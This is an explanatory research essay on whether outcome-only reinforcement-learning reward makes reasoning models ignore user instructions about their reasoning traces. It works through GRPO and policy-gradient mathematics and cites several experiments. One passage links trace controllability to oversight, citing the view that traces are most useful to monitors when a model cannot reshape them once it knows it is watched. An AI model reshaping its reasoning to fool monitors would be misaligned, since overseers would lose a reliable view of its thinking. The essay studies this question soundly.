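# Does outcome-only reward make reasoning models stop following instructions about their reasoning?

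## What an outcome reward sees and what it ignores

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a sum, it typically restates the question, tries a calculation and checks it. This working, called the reasoning trace, appears between two special markers. The short reply after the closing marker is the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models both work this way.

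A user can give instructions about the answer ("answer in French") or about the trace ("reason in French"). A trace instruction is a request about the form or content of the trace, such as its language, its length or words it must avoid. Trace compliance is the share of traces that satisfy the trace instruction in their prompt. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions with one trace instruction each. Six open models complied 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to reasoning written out in the answer.

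Users want control over the reasoning trace for ordinary reasons, such as reading it in their own language or keeping it short enough to afford. People who oversee AI systems may prefer traces that a model cannot reshape on request because, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) argues, traces are most useful when they stay informative even after a model recognises that someone is monitoring them.

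Van Deventer and colleagues write that why models so rarely comply with instructions about their reasoning is an open question. One possible explanation involves the last stage of training, in which a program rewards the model for correct final answers regardless of how the reasoning trace looks.

### How a reasoning model gets trained

Developers train these models in stages, and the stages affect the reasoning trace differently. *Olmo 3* is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published its data and intermediate models along with the finished ones.

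In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a body of text, here up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The Olmo team then added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which already included instructions and some thinking traces.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model were about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, one of them DeepSeek-R1. This stage supervises the trace directly, because every token of the example is a target. The model would presumably learn to obey trace instructions if the examples contained such instructions followed by traces that obeyed them, but mostly they don't. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*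 (2026) observes that instructions are generally designed for final answers, and its training experiments required a new set of trace instructions.

Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. Olmo 3's preference training used about 200,000 such pairs.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, uses no example text. The model generates several outputs for one prompt, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes groups of 16 outputs per question. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to this stage, and its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose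 from under 16% to almost 78%. Its traces also grew steadily longer even though the reward did not depend on length, so rewarding answers alone can change traces a great deal.

### One prompt, two traces, the same reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines it as 1 if the submitted answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

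Kwon and colleagues open with an example of what this leads to. The prompt instructs the model to use fewer than five words when reasoning, then asks for 10 + 5. DeepSeek-R1 answered 15, but its trace began by noting that the user wanted reasoning of under five words, and that remark alone exceeded the limit. A complying trace might have been "Ten plus five, fifteen". In the table below, the second row is R1's real output, and the other three are invented for comparison.

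| Reasoning trace | Trace instruction satisfied? | Final answer | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten plus five, fifteen" | yes | 15 | 1 |
| A rambling remark about the word limit | no | 15 | 1 |
| "Ten plus five, sixteen" | yes | 16 | 0 |
| A long calculation with a slip in it | no | 16 | 0 |

If the two correct outputs had appeared in the same group during training, the algorithm would have reinforced them equally. Reward indifference means that two outputs with the same final answer get the same reward, whatever their traces contain.

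Developers could reward models for following instructions about their reasoning, because a few lines of code can check most of the instructions in *ReasonIF* (all capitals, no commas, a word limit). They already train on instructions of this general sort. The Olmo 3 reinforcement learning data, for example, cover instruction following as well as mathematics, code and chat. But when the checker for such prompts covers only the answer, the model earns no reward for following instructions in its trace. This is consistent with the benchmark gap, in which models follow instructions better in their answers than in their traces.

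Rewards used in practice don't quite fit the definition of outcome-only reward. R1-Zero's reward included a format term, weighted equally with accuracy, for putting the reasoning between the right markers. For the full R1, DeepSeek added a term for the proportion of the trace in the target language. In a later phase, it scored helpfulness on the final summary only, but harmlessness on the whole response, including the trace. The language term comes close to rewarding a model for following an instruction about its trace, but the other terms don't check whether the trace follows the prompt's instructions. So for a released model, it is only approximately true that the reward ignores whether the trace follows instructions. The approximation is probably decent for most instructions about the trace and poor for those about its language.

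### Who has proposed the explanation

Kwon and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that poor compliance with instructions about reasoning traces may come from a training pipeline that applies reinforcement learning at scale to improve reasoning while "little attention" goes to the traces. Their paper presents a benchmark, and they ran no reinforcement learning to test this explanation. It could mean that the models never learned to follow trace instructions and reinforcement learning didn't fix that, or that they once followed them moderately well and reinforcement learning made them worse at it.

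Alignment researchers discussing the question on forums have favoured the second reading. One commenter argued that most reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning for instruction following before reinforcement learning, which then makes their traces less obedient without removing the obedience entirely. As evidence, the commenter offered an anecdote without transcripts. Told to write one word twenty times in its trace and nothing more, R1 would tend to run on for over a minute, while a DeepSeek model without reasoning training had no trouble. Under a post about an automated experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, another commenter treated low control over traces as something models acquire during reinforcement learning, though the post itself leaned towards the view that models have the ability and ordinary prompts fail to bring it out.

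None of this tests whether models never learned to follow instructions about their reasoning traces, or learned to and then did so less as training went on. Compliance should be low before reinforcement learning starts and stay low in the first case, but start higher and fall in the second. The two cases can't be distinguished by measuring only finished models.

Two related arguments are more formal. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on an outcome reward lets a model's language drift without limit from human language, while supervised fine-tuning keeps the drift within a fixed bound. As they recognise, this does not show that the reward pushes the model to drift. They attribute the drift seen in practice to tasks that the starting model could not already do. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, make a similar argument about personas, meaning prompts that tell a model to respond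 as, say, a mathematician or a kindergartener. Neither paper is about instructions for reasoning traces, but both rely on the fact that the reward scores only the outcome.

### What the explanation claims

Reward indifference tends to travel as a single idea. It contains three claims, which can hold or fail separately.

Under an outcome-only reward, a model gets no direct credit for following instructions about its reasoning trace. This no-credit claim is true by definition, so disputing it for a particular model requires showing that the model's reward did depend on the trace.

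The correlation claim is that training changes the trace even though the reward doesn't score it. People describe outcome rewards as leaving the trace alone, and Sullivan and Koller write that this kind of training places no optimisation pressure on it. That is right about the reward function but misleading about the training. For each output, the algorithm computes an advantage, which is how far the output's reward lies above or below the average for the same prompt. The advantage scales the update to every token of the output, including the trace. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* that training encourages or discourages a trace as a whole, so a correct answer can reinforce flawed steps that preceded it.

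Sullivan and Koller's own expression for the reward leads to the same place. For a prompt x, the probability of the correct answer y is a sum over all possible traces z:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes trace z, and π(y | x, z) is the probability that it then gives the correct answer. One way to raise the total is to make traces that tend to lead to correct answers more likely. Any feature that correlates with success, such as compliance, then becomes more common, whether or not it caused the success.

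Training on outcomes doesn't determine how closely a model's reasoning trace is connected to its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that such training made Qwen2.5 models more accurate on reasoning tasks without reliably making their reasoning more important to the answer, or sufficient for it. When the connection is loose, much about the trace can vary without lowering the reward.

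The most informative of the three claims is that compliance should fall fastest for instructions with the largest success gap. An instruction's success gap is the success rate of non-complying traces minus that of complying traces on the same prompt.

Suppose a model produces 16 outputs for a hard contest problem with a tight word limit. Four keep to the limit, and one of those reaches the right answer. Twelve exceed it, and nine of those are right. The success rate is therefore 25% within the limit and 75% over it, a difference of 50 percentage points. Training reinforces the nine overlong outputs and one short output that are right, and discourages the three of each that are wrong. Breaking the limit becomes more common because the reward doesn't penalise it and more of the correct outputs are overlong.

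Suppose the instruction is to avoid commas, and leaving them out makes no difference to the arithmetic. Three of four complying outputs are right, and so are nine of twelve non-complying outputs. Both rates are 75%, so the rewards in the group don't favor either kind of trace. If an instruction improves accuracy, as one to verify the result before answering perhaps would, training should make compliance with it more frequent. An equally steep decline in compliance for instructions that lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it would therefore count against the claim that compliance falls because it lowers accuracy.

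In a mathematical model by Oh and colleagues, training on an outcome reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, multiplies the probability of each reasoning style by a factor that grows with how often the starting model answers correctly in that style. Training therefore favours some styles over others even though the reward has no term for style. If complying and not complying with an instruction are treated as two styles, the same result implies that training makes compliance less likely when the starting model is less accurate while complying. Oh and colleagues call their model stylised, and it does assume that a persona prompt affects the reasoning only through a hidden style variable.

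### Training prompts with and without a trace instruction

The arithmetic about word limits and commas assumed that the training prompt contained the instruction. A plain contest problem has no trace instruction. Its sixteen outputs can differ in length, language and punctuation, but none of them complies or fails to comply, so the compliance cost is undefined. The claim about that cost therefore applies directly only to training prompts with trace instructions, which are probably a small minority if *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* is right about how people write instructions.

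Training on plain prompts can still lower compliance indirectly. It strengthens habits, such as a default language, a usual length or a stock opening phrase, and these may persist when a user later asks for something else. How far compliance then falls depends on how strong the habit is and how easily an instruction overrides it, but not, at least directly, on how much the instruction reduces accuracy. The two effects can be hard to separate. If long traces score better on plain mathematics problems, training makes them habitual and compliance with word limits falls, but word limits also reduce accuracy. A benchmark of released models could therefore find the lowest compliance on the instructions that reduce accuracy most, whether the cause is habit or the loss of accuracy itself.

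Oh and colleagues came closest to directly comparing the two kinds of prompt. They trained two copies of the same model on school mathematics problems with the same answer-only reward, one with plain prompts and the other with a randomly chosen persona added to each prompt. They then used PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark, to score how consistently each model stayed in character. The starting model scored 3.19, the model trained on plain prompts scored 3.06, and the model trained with personas scored 3.41.

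The reward in both runs took no account of the persona, so the difference came from the prompts. The differences are modest, reported without error bars, and concern role-play rather than reasoning traces. A reward that ignores the persona fits the fall to 3.06 better than the rise to 3.41. If outcome reward changes a behavior only through its effect on correctness, staying in character should have become more common only if in-character outputs were more often correct. It isn't obvious that solving a mathematics problem in the manner of a kindergartener would have that effect. Perhaps practice with varied personas helps for some other reason. An experiment that leaves trace instructions out of its training prompts can show whether compliance falls, but it can't directly test whether compliance falls because it makes correct answers less likely.

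## What the mathematics of policy gradients predicts

When a training prompt does contain an instruction about the reasoning trace, a short calculation with three numbers gives the rough effect of an outcome reward on compliance. The numbers are how often the model complies, how often it succeeds when it complies, and how often it succeeds when it doesn't. Most of the derivation is over thirty years old.

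### One reward for every token

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradient methods. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, and a language model is one, since it assigns a probability to each possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. Write π(o | x) for the probability that the model writes the whole output o, trace and answer together, after prompt x, and r(o) for that output's reward. The expected reward on the prompt is

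J = Σ_o π(o | x) · r(o)

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The sum runs over every possible output, far too many to enumerate. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the sum turns into an average over outputs that the model actually writes:

∇J = E[ r(o) · ∇ log π(o | x) ]

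An output's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

∇J = E[ r(o) · Σ_t ∇ log π(o_t | x, o_<t) ]

Here o_t is the token at position t and o_<t is everything before it. Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely. r(o) multiplies every term, so a comma early in the trace gets the same factor as the digits of the answer.

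*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) derived this rule for networks of randomly firing units and named it REINFORCE. In one version, which fits reasoning models almost exactly, the network makes a series of choices, a single reward arrives at the end, and the rule applies that reward to every step. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises expected reward. Because this guarantee holds only on average, a useless remark in a correct trace loses its undeserved credit only over many samples, some with the remark and some without.

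In practice one subtracts a baseline b from the reward, so that each token's factor is r(o) − b. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong outputs would have no effect. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the output, because probabilities always sum to one and the average of ∇ log π is therefore zero. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues showed more generally, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, that the baseline can be any function of the state (for a language model, the prompt). A good baseline makes single updates less noisy. They note that the relative value of the actions within each state has to be right, while differences in value between states don't affect the average update.

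### Advantages within a group

DeepSeek-R1's groups of outputs belong to an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's average reward instead. If the reward comes only at the end, the advantage of token t in output i is

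A_(i,t) = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on t, so the trace and the answer share one advantage.

In the earlier word-limit example, ten of the sixteen outputs are correct. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct output has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one has −1.29. These advantages sum to −3.10 over the four short traces (one correct, three wrong) and +3.10 over the twelve overlong traces (nine correct, three wrong). In the comma example, the advantages sum to zero for both kinds of trace.

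*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. Tokens in the same trace can therefore have different advantages, whereas with the paper's outcome reward they all have the same one.

GRPO differs from the plain policy gradient in some details that matter here. Its baseline for each output is the group's average reward, which includes that output's own reward. This breaks Williams's condition, but before the division by the standard deviation it only shrinks the average update, to 15/16 of its size in a group of sixteen. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each output, so each token in a correct trace of 1,000 tokens is reinforced a tenth as strongly as each token in a correct trace of 100. Two outputs with equal rewards but different lengths therefore don't have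 quite the same effect on how well the model follows instructions about length.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which the outputs vary little in correctness, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 0.14 for one with a 98% success rate, so the same deviation from the mean counts three and a half times as much on the second prompt. But according to the textbook, dropping the division would give less weight to questions with a few right answers among many wrong ones, which are arguably a valuable signal.

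### A single choice, to comply or not

To get from tokens to compliance, treat the whole output as the result of one choice. The model complies with the trace instruction with probability p. It then answers correctly with probability a₁ if it complied and a₀ if it did not. This is a caricature, since real models comply or fail token by token, but it keeps the part of the problem that the reward can affect. The expected reward is

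J = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀

A network doesn't store p directly. It produces a score z, called a logit, which can be any number, and a squashing function turns it into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 means p = 0.5. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the gradient on the compliance logit is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)

This is also a covariance. Let C be 1 for a complying output and 0 otherwise, and let R be the reward. Among outputs for this one prompt,

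Cov(C, R) = E[C·R] − E[C]·E[R] = p·a₁ − p·(p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀) = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)

The within-prompt covariance of compliance and success therefore equals the pull of an outcome reward on the compliance logit. The difference a₀ − a₁ is the success gap from the earlier examples. A positive gap pulls compliance down and a negative gap pulls it up. The other factor, p(1 − p), measures how much compliance varies among outputs for the prompt.

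Williams came close to this formula in 1992. His simplest unit has two actions, 0 and 1, and its logit moves in proportion to r·(y − p), where r is the reward, y is the action taken and p is the probability of action 1. If action 1 is complying, this expression averages p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀), where a₁ and a₀ are the average rewards for complying and not complying. For a language model's many options, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reproduces a proof that one step of plain policy gradient changes an option's logit by the learning rate times the option's probability times its advantage. The advantage of complying is a₁ minus the average reward, or (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀), so the change is again proportional to p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀).

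### How fast compliance moves

A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the logit by η times the covariance. The probability then changes by that amount times the slope of the squashing function:

Δp ≈ η · p²(1 − p)² · (a₁ − a₀)

So p(1 − p) enters twice. The gradient is small when compliance is rare, and the squashing function is also nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, where the plain gradient measures how far the parameters move. In this model that means dividing the logit's gradient by p(1 − p), which leaves

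Δp ≈ η · p(1 − p) · (a₁ − a₀)

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) traces the difference to the function that turns logits into probabilities. This function makes plain policy gradient weight each option's update by its current probability, and the natural gradient cancels that weighting. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies the resulting update as an old algorithm called multiplicative weights. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the formula, in which an option's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(η·advantage). The result about reasoning styles by Oh and colleagues has the same multiplicative form.

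The table works through four cases. The last two columns give the change in p per unit of learning rate.

| p | a₁ (complying) | a₀ (not complying) | Within-prompt covariance | Change in p, plain gradient | Change in p, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.0125 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.8 | about −0.004 | about −0.00008 | about −0.004 |
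| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.0125 | +0.05 |

Complying lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points in both the first and third rows. But compliance falls about 13 times more slowly when it starts at 2% than when it starts at 50% under the natural gradient, and about 160 times more slowly under the plain gradient.

The instructions that lower accuracy most therefore lose compliance fastest only when starting compliance is similar. An instruction that lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points but starts at 2% compliance has a covariance of −0.004. One that lowers accuracy by only 5 points but starts at 50% has a covariance of −0.0125, so its compliance falls about three times as fast in percentage points. Researchers could instead compare changes in z, the log-odds of complying. Under the natural gradient, this would remove the dependence on p, since z changes by η(a₁ − a₀). Under the plain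 gradient, it would remove only one of the two factors of p(1 − p).

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which affects how far compliance falls as well as how fast. If the reward is not normalised and the penalty has weight β, the two-option model settles where the odds of complying equal the starting odds times e^((a₁ − a₀)/β). *DeepSeekMath* used a weight of 0.04. With that weight, compliance would fall from 50% to below 1% if following the instruction lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, and to about 44% if it lowered accuracy by one point. A penalty of ordinary size would therefore protect compliance much better when following the instruction lowers accuracy only slightly.

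### An experiment with the language of the trace

An experiment by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, comes close to this model, although they were studying generalisation and their prompts contained no trace instructions. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label A or B. On B questions, the model learned to answer correctly if its trace was in Chinese and to refuse if it was in English. On A questions, it learned the reverse. After fine-tuning, 42% of its traces on B questions were in Chinese. These led to correct answers 88% of the time, and the English traces led to refusals 98% of the time.

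They then ran GRPO on B questions only, with a reward of 1 for the correct letter and no term for language. If writing in Chinese counts as "complying", then p is 0.42, a₁ is 0.88 and a₀ is at most 0.02, so the covariance is about +0.21, four times the largest in the table above. After 200 updates, 97% of the traces on B questions were in Chinese, and accuracy had risen from 38% to 87%. The two-option formula for expected reward also fits the starting accuracy, since 0.42 × 0.88 plus 0.58 × 0.02 is 0.38.

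The language of the trace changed in the direction the covariance predicts. The experiment is a weak test of the rate of change, because the fine-tuning created a success gap of 86 points and few real instructions would have a gap close to that size.

The formula explains the results on A questions less well. Chinese traces on those questions led to refusals 98% of the time, and English ones led to correct answers 90% of the time. Training on them would have pulled the model towards English about as strongly as training on B questions pulled it towards Chinese. But the model wasn't trained on A questions, and its share of Chinese traces on them rose from 40% to 95%, while accuracy fell from 55% to 11%. A habit learned in training can therefore carry over to other prompts even when it makes success less likely on them. Habits learned on plain mathematics prompts might well carry over in this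 way to the same prompts with a trace instruction added.

### When the covariance is zero

The formula applies only to training prompts with a trace instruction, and even for those prompts it predicts no change in two situations, both probably common.

Compliance has to vary among the outputs for one prompt. If every output complies or none does, p(1 − p) is zero, and the reward can't favour one kind of trace over the other however expensive the instruction is. In finite groups this happens well before p reaches zero. At 2% compliance, a group of sixteen outputs has a 72% chance of containing no complying trace at all, and even a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, has a 27% chance. So an instruction that a model almost never follows will hardly lose any more compliance. It will hardly gain any either, even if following it would raise accuracy, because successes that never occur in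 the sample can't earn reinforcement. (Some instructions may be in this position from the first few tokens of the trace.)

Success also has to vary within a group. When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions that implementations add a small constant to it for stability. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of sixteen answers will be all correct. If it always solves the problem, whether or not it complies, the compliance cost is zero by definition.

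A null result is therefore easy to get by accident. If the training problems are too easy, or the model initially follows the instructions only 1% of the time, a run can show no difference between instructions that barely reduce accuracy and those that reduce it a lot, even if the explanation is correct. A fair test would use moderately difficult problems and a starting model that follows each instruction perhaps a quarter to three quarters of the time.

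### Easy prompts and hard prompts

Compliance and success can also be correlated across prompts without being correlated within any of them. The table below has two invented prompts, one easy and one hard, that both include an instruction to keep the trace short. The model tends to write less on the easy prompt, so it complies more often there. Complying makes no difference to accuracy on either prompt.

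| | Compliance | Success if complying | Success if not complying | Covariance of compliance and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 80% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Hard prompt | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Both together | 50% | 78% | 42% | +0.09 |

Training won't make compliance more common, even though complying traces succeed 36 points more often when these outputs are pooled. GRPO compares each output with its own prompt's success rate, 90% for the easy prompt and 30% for the hard one, so complying traces have an average advantage of zero on each prompt.

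A baseline common to both prompts, 60% here, would give complying traces an average advantage of +0.18 and the others −0.18. The result of Sutton and colleagues implies that even this baseline wouldn't change the expected update. On the easy prompt, nearly every trace would be pushed up, whether or not it complied. Since probabilities must sum to one, those pushes cancel on average, though not exactly in any particular batch. The per-prompt baseline removes the spurious correlation between compliance and advantage, which would otherwise add noise to individual batches.

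For the same reason, we can't determine how much compliance lowers accuracy from a benchmark that reports only total accuracy for complying and non-complying traces. With slightly different numbers in the table, complying traces would have higher pooled accuracy even though the instruction lowers accuracy on both prompts. The comparison requires several outputs for each prompt.

Researchers also commonly measure how much accuracy drops when they add the instruction to the prompt. This doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose by following the instruction either, because a model that ignores a word limit will show no drop, even if obeying the limit would make it much less accurate.

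The gradient depends on a₁ and a₀ as they occur in the samples, whatever produced them, so the compliance cost can also differ from the harm that complying causes. For example, if a model tends to ramble when an attempt is already going wrong, its overlong traces will fail more often than its short ones. Training will then favour the short ones even if the word limit itself reduces accuracy somewhat.

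### How far to trust the approximation

The formulas above describe one small step on one logit. A real update changes billions of parameters that all prompts share, and the optimizer rescales the gradient before applying it. No one seems to have checked the compliance formula in a real training run, but researchers have checked a closely related formula. It predicts the change in a model's entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) from a covariance between token probabilities and advantages.

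Their results conflict. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared the formula's predictions with the outcomes over 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, from 11 training runs. The formula got the direction of the change right in 42 of them, with a median error of about 13% in its size. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak correlations between such covariances and the change in entropy. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, while real training uses a different optimizer. The two papers may also have looked at different timescales. The theory in the second concerns consecutive training steps, and both quantities it tracked fluctuated noticeably, whereas measuring between checkpoints would average out much of the noise. If that explains the conflict, the covariance predicts where a run's entropy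 ends up better than it predicts the effect of any single update. This explanation is a guess, and entropy doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions about its reasoning.

Considering only two options hides a different problem that appears with three or more. Barzdukas and colleagues derive the general rule for a mixture of fixed policies under plain gradient ascent. Each policy's logit changes in proportion to its current share multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average. In the invented example below, some traces comply, some ignore the instruction but reason competently, and the rest drift off topic and never reach an answer.

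| Kind of trace | Share | Success | Change in share, plain gradient | Change in share, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | 10% | 70% | −0.001 | +0.021 |
| Competent, not complying | 60% | 70% | +0.055 | +0.126 |
| Wandering | 30% | 0% | −0.054 | −0.147 |

Complying traces succeed 70% of the time and non-complying ones, taken together, 47%. The covariance between compliance and success is therefore positive, and the two-option model predicts that compliance will rise. It does rise under the natural gradient, but it falls slightly under the plain gradient. The logit for complying goes up, but the logit for competent non-compliance starts from a larger share and goes up six times as much. Competent non-compliance therefore gains all of the probability that the wandering traces lose, and a little from the complying traces.

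Barzdukas and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under plain gradient ascent, policies with less than the best success rate eventually vanish, and among those tied for the best, the one that was initially most common keeps growing relative to the others. Under the natural gradient, the ratio between tied policies stays fixed. Real optimizers match neither case exactly, so if a model seldom follows an instruction initially, a modest fall in compliance during training is not by itself evidence that following the instruction reduced accuracy.

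## How compliance can fall when it costs nothing

If leaving out commas doesn't affect a model's accuracy, traces that follow a no-commas instruction earn reward as often as traces that don't, so an outcome reward should on average leave compliance unchanged. Compliance may still fall during training, possibly because of chance in small samples, a general loss of variety in the model's traces, habits learned from prompts without trace instructions, longer traces, or rewards for the style of the answer. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern across instructions, so the pattern can help show whether a decline is related to accuracy.

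### Luck and the pull of the starting model

The covariance is zero only on average. In a group of 16 outputs, the complying ones will often include more or fewer correct answers than their share by chance, and the resulting update is the same as if complying had affected accuracy. Suppose a model complies half the time and answers correctly 70% of the time either way. The gradient for its compliance logit, estimated from a single group, has a standard deviation of about 0.055 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards). Even if complying lowered accuracy by 20 points, the true gradient would be only −0.05, about the same size as this chance variation.

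Over N groups, however, the steady pull grows in proportion to N, while the noise grows only in proportion to √N. With the numbers above, a five-point success gap overtakes the typical noise after about 20 groups, and a one-point gap after about 500. Noise should therefore have little effect on the outcome of a run with many thousands of groups that contain the instruction.

Luck raises the log-odds of complying as often as it lowers them, but equal steps in log-odds can change compliance by different numbers of percentage points. From 90% compliance, one unit up leads to 96% and one unit down to 77%, for an average of 86%. From 10%, the same two steps lead to an average of 14%. Averaged over many runs, luck alone would therefore slightly lower compliance with instructions that the model followed reliably at the start and slightly raise it for those it rarely followed.

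A random reward shows the effect of chance alone. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, rewarding its outputs by coin flip, and its accuracy on validation problems resembled a random walk. They also calculated how one coin-flip update affects a choice between two options. On average, the choice becomes more one-sided if the likelier option starts below about 82%, and less one-sided if it starts above that. This holds whichever option is likelier, so the effect doesn't favour ignoring an instruction over following it.

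*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) writes the GRPO objective with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, −β·D(π_θ ‖ π_ref). Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the starting one, and D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. If following an instruction doesn't reduce the reward, the penalty pulls compliance back towards its starting rate when it drifts by chance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports a similar argument that the penalty preserves variety by keeping the model near a stable reference. If an earlier stage of training had already lowered compliance, the penalty can also keep it low. But it can't by itself push compliance below the starting rate on the prompts where it applies.

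Even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, reinforcement learning seems to stay close to it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no such penalty. They trained other copies on the same prompts by supervised fine-tuning, then tested all the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval, which consists of instructions that a program can check. As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on these benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

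Their explanation is that reinforcement learning only reweights outputs the model already produces. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy gradient training with a 0/1 reward ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. A model that could represent any policy would therefore keep its correct outputs in their original proportions and drop the rest.

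We can apply that to the earlier groups of sixteen outputs. In the word-limit example, one of the ten correct outputs kept to the limit, so compliance would fall from 25% to 10% and then stop falling. In the comma example, three of the twelve correct outputs complied, so compliance would stay at 25%. In the two-option model from the previous section, compliance with the word limit would eventually fall to zero without a penalty, because the success rate of short traces is fixed. In the result by Shenfeld and colleagues, the trained model also gets better at answering correctly in short traces. Real training presumably falls somewhere between the two, but compliance with the comma instruction doesn't change in either.

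This counts against large neutral drift, though not decisively. The language model was small and didn't write a separate reasoning trace, and IFEval tests instructions about answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also plot the old benchmarks as one combined score per model, which could hide a fall confined to instruction following. Forgetting also grew as training moved models further from their starting point. A curve based only on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. Training at the scale of R1-Zero may move a model much further than these runs did.

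The same experiments suggest that compliance may fall before reinforcement learning, during supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning when the examples came from a model they had already trained with reinforcement learning. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the examples were from the outputs of the model being fine-tuned. Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples came from other models, so they were probably some distance from its own outputs. If fine-tuning erased some earlier ability to follow trace instructions, compliance would already be low when reinforcement learning began.

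### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more alike. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that entropy dropped sharply early in training in run after run, unless the developers intervened. It explains the drop with a covariance. Chen and colleagues restate the formula for whole outputs, leaving out the learning rate:

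H(π_new) − H(π_old) ≈ −Cov( log π_old(o | x), A(x, o) )

H is entropy, π_old and π_new are the model before and after an update, and A is the advantage of output o. If the outputs the model already favours also tend to be right, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. According to *The Entropy Mechanism*, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain why entropy kept falling.

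Loss of variety could lower compliance when the model rarely produces complying traces. If training squared the probabilities of complying and not complying, then rescaled them to sum to one, a model that complied 30% of the time would then comply 16% of the time, while one that complied 70% of the time would comply 84% of the time. Loss of variety should therefore lower compliance with instructions the model mostly ignored and raise it for those it mostly followed, regardless of how those instructions affect accuracy. Luck has the opposite effect on average, moving compliance towards 50%.

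With real traces, a model could comply in most of its outputs but word them in thousands of different ways, each less likely than its one stock way of not complying. If probability then concentrates on the likeliest individual traces, compliance could fall even from well above 50%.

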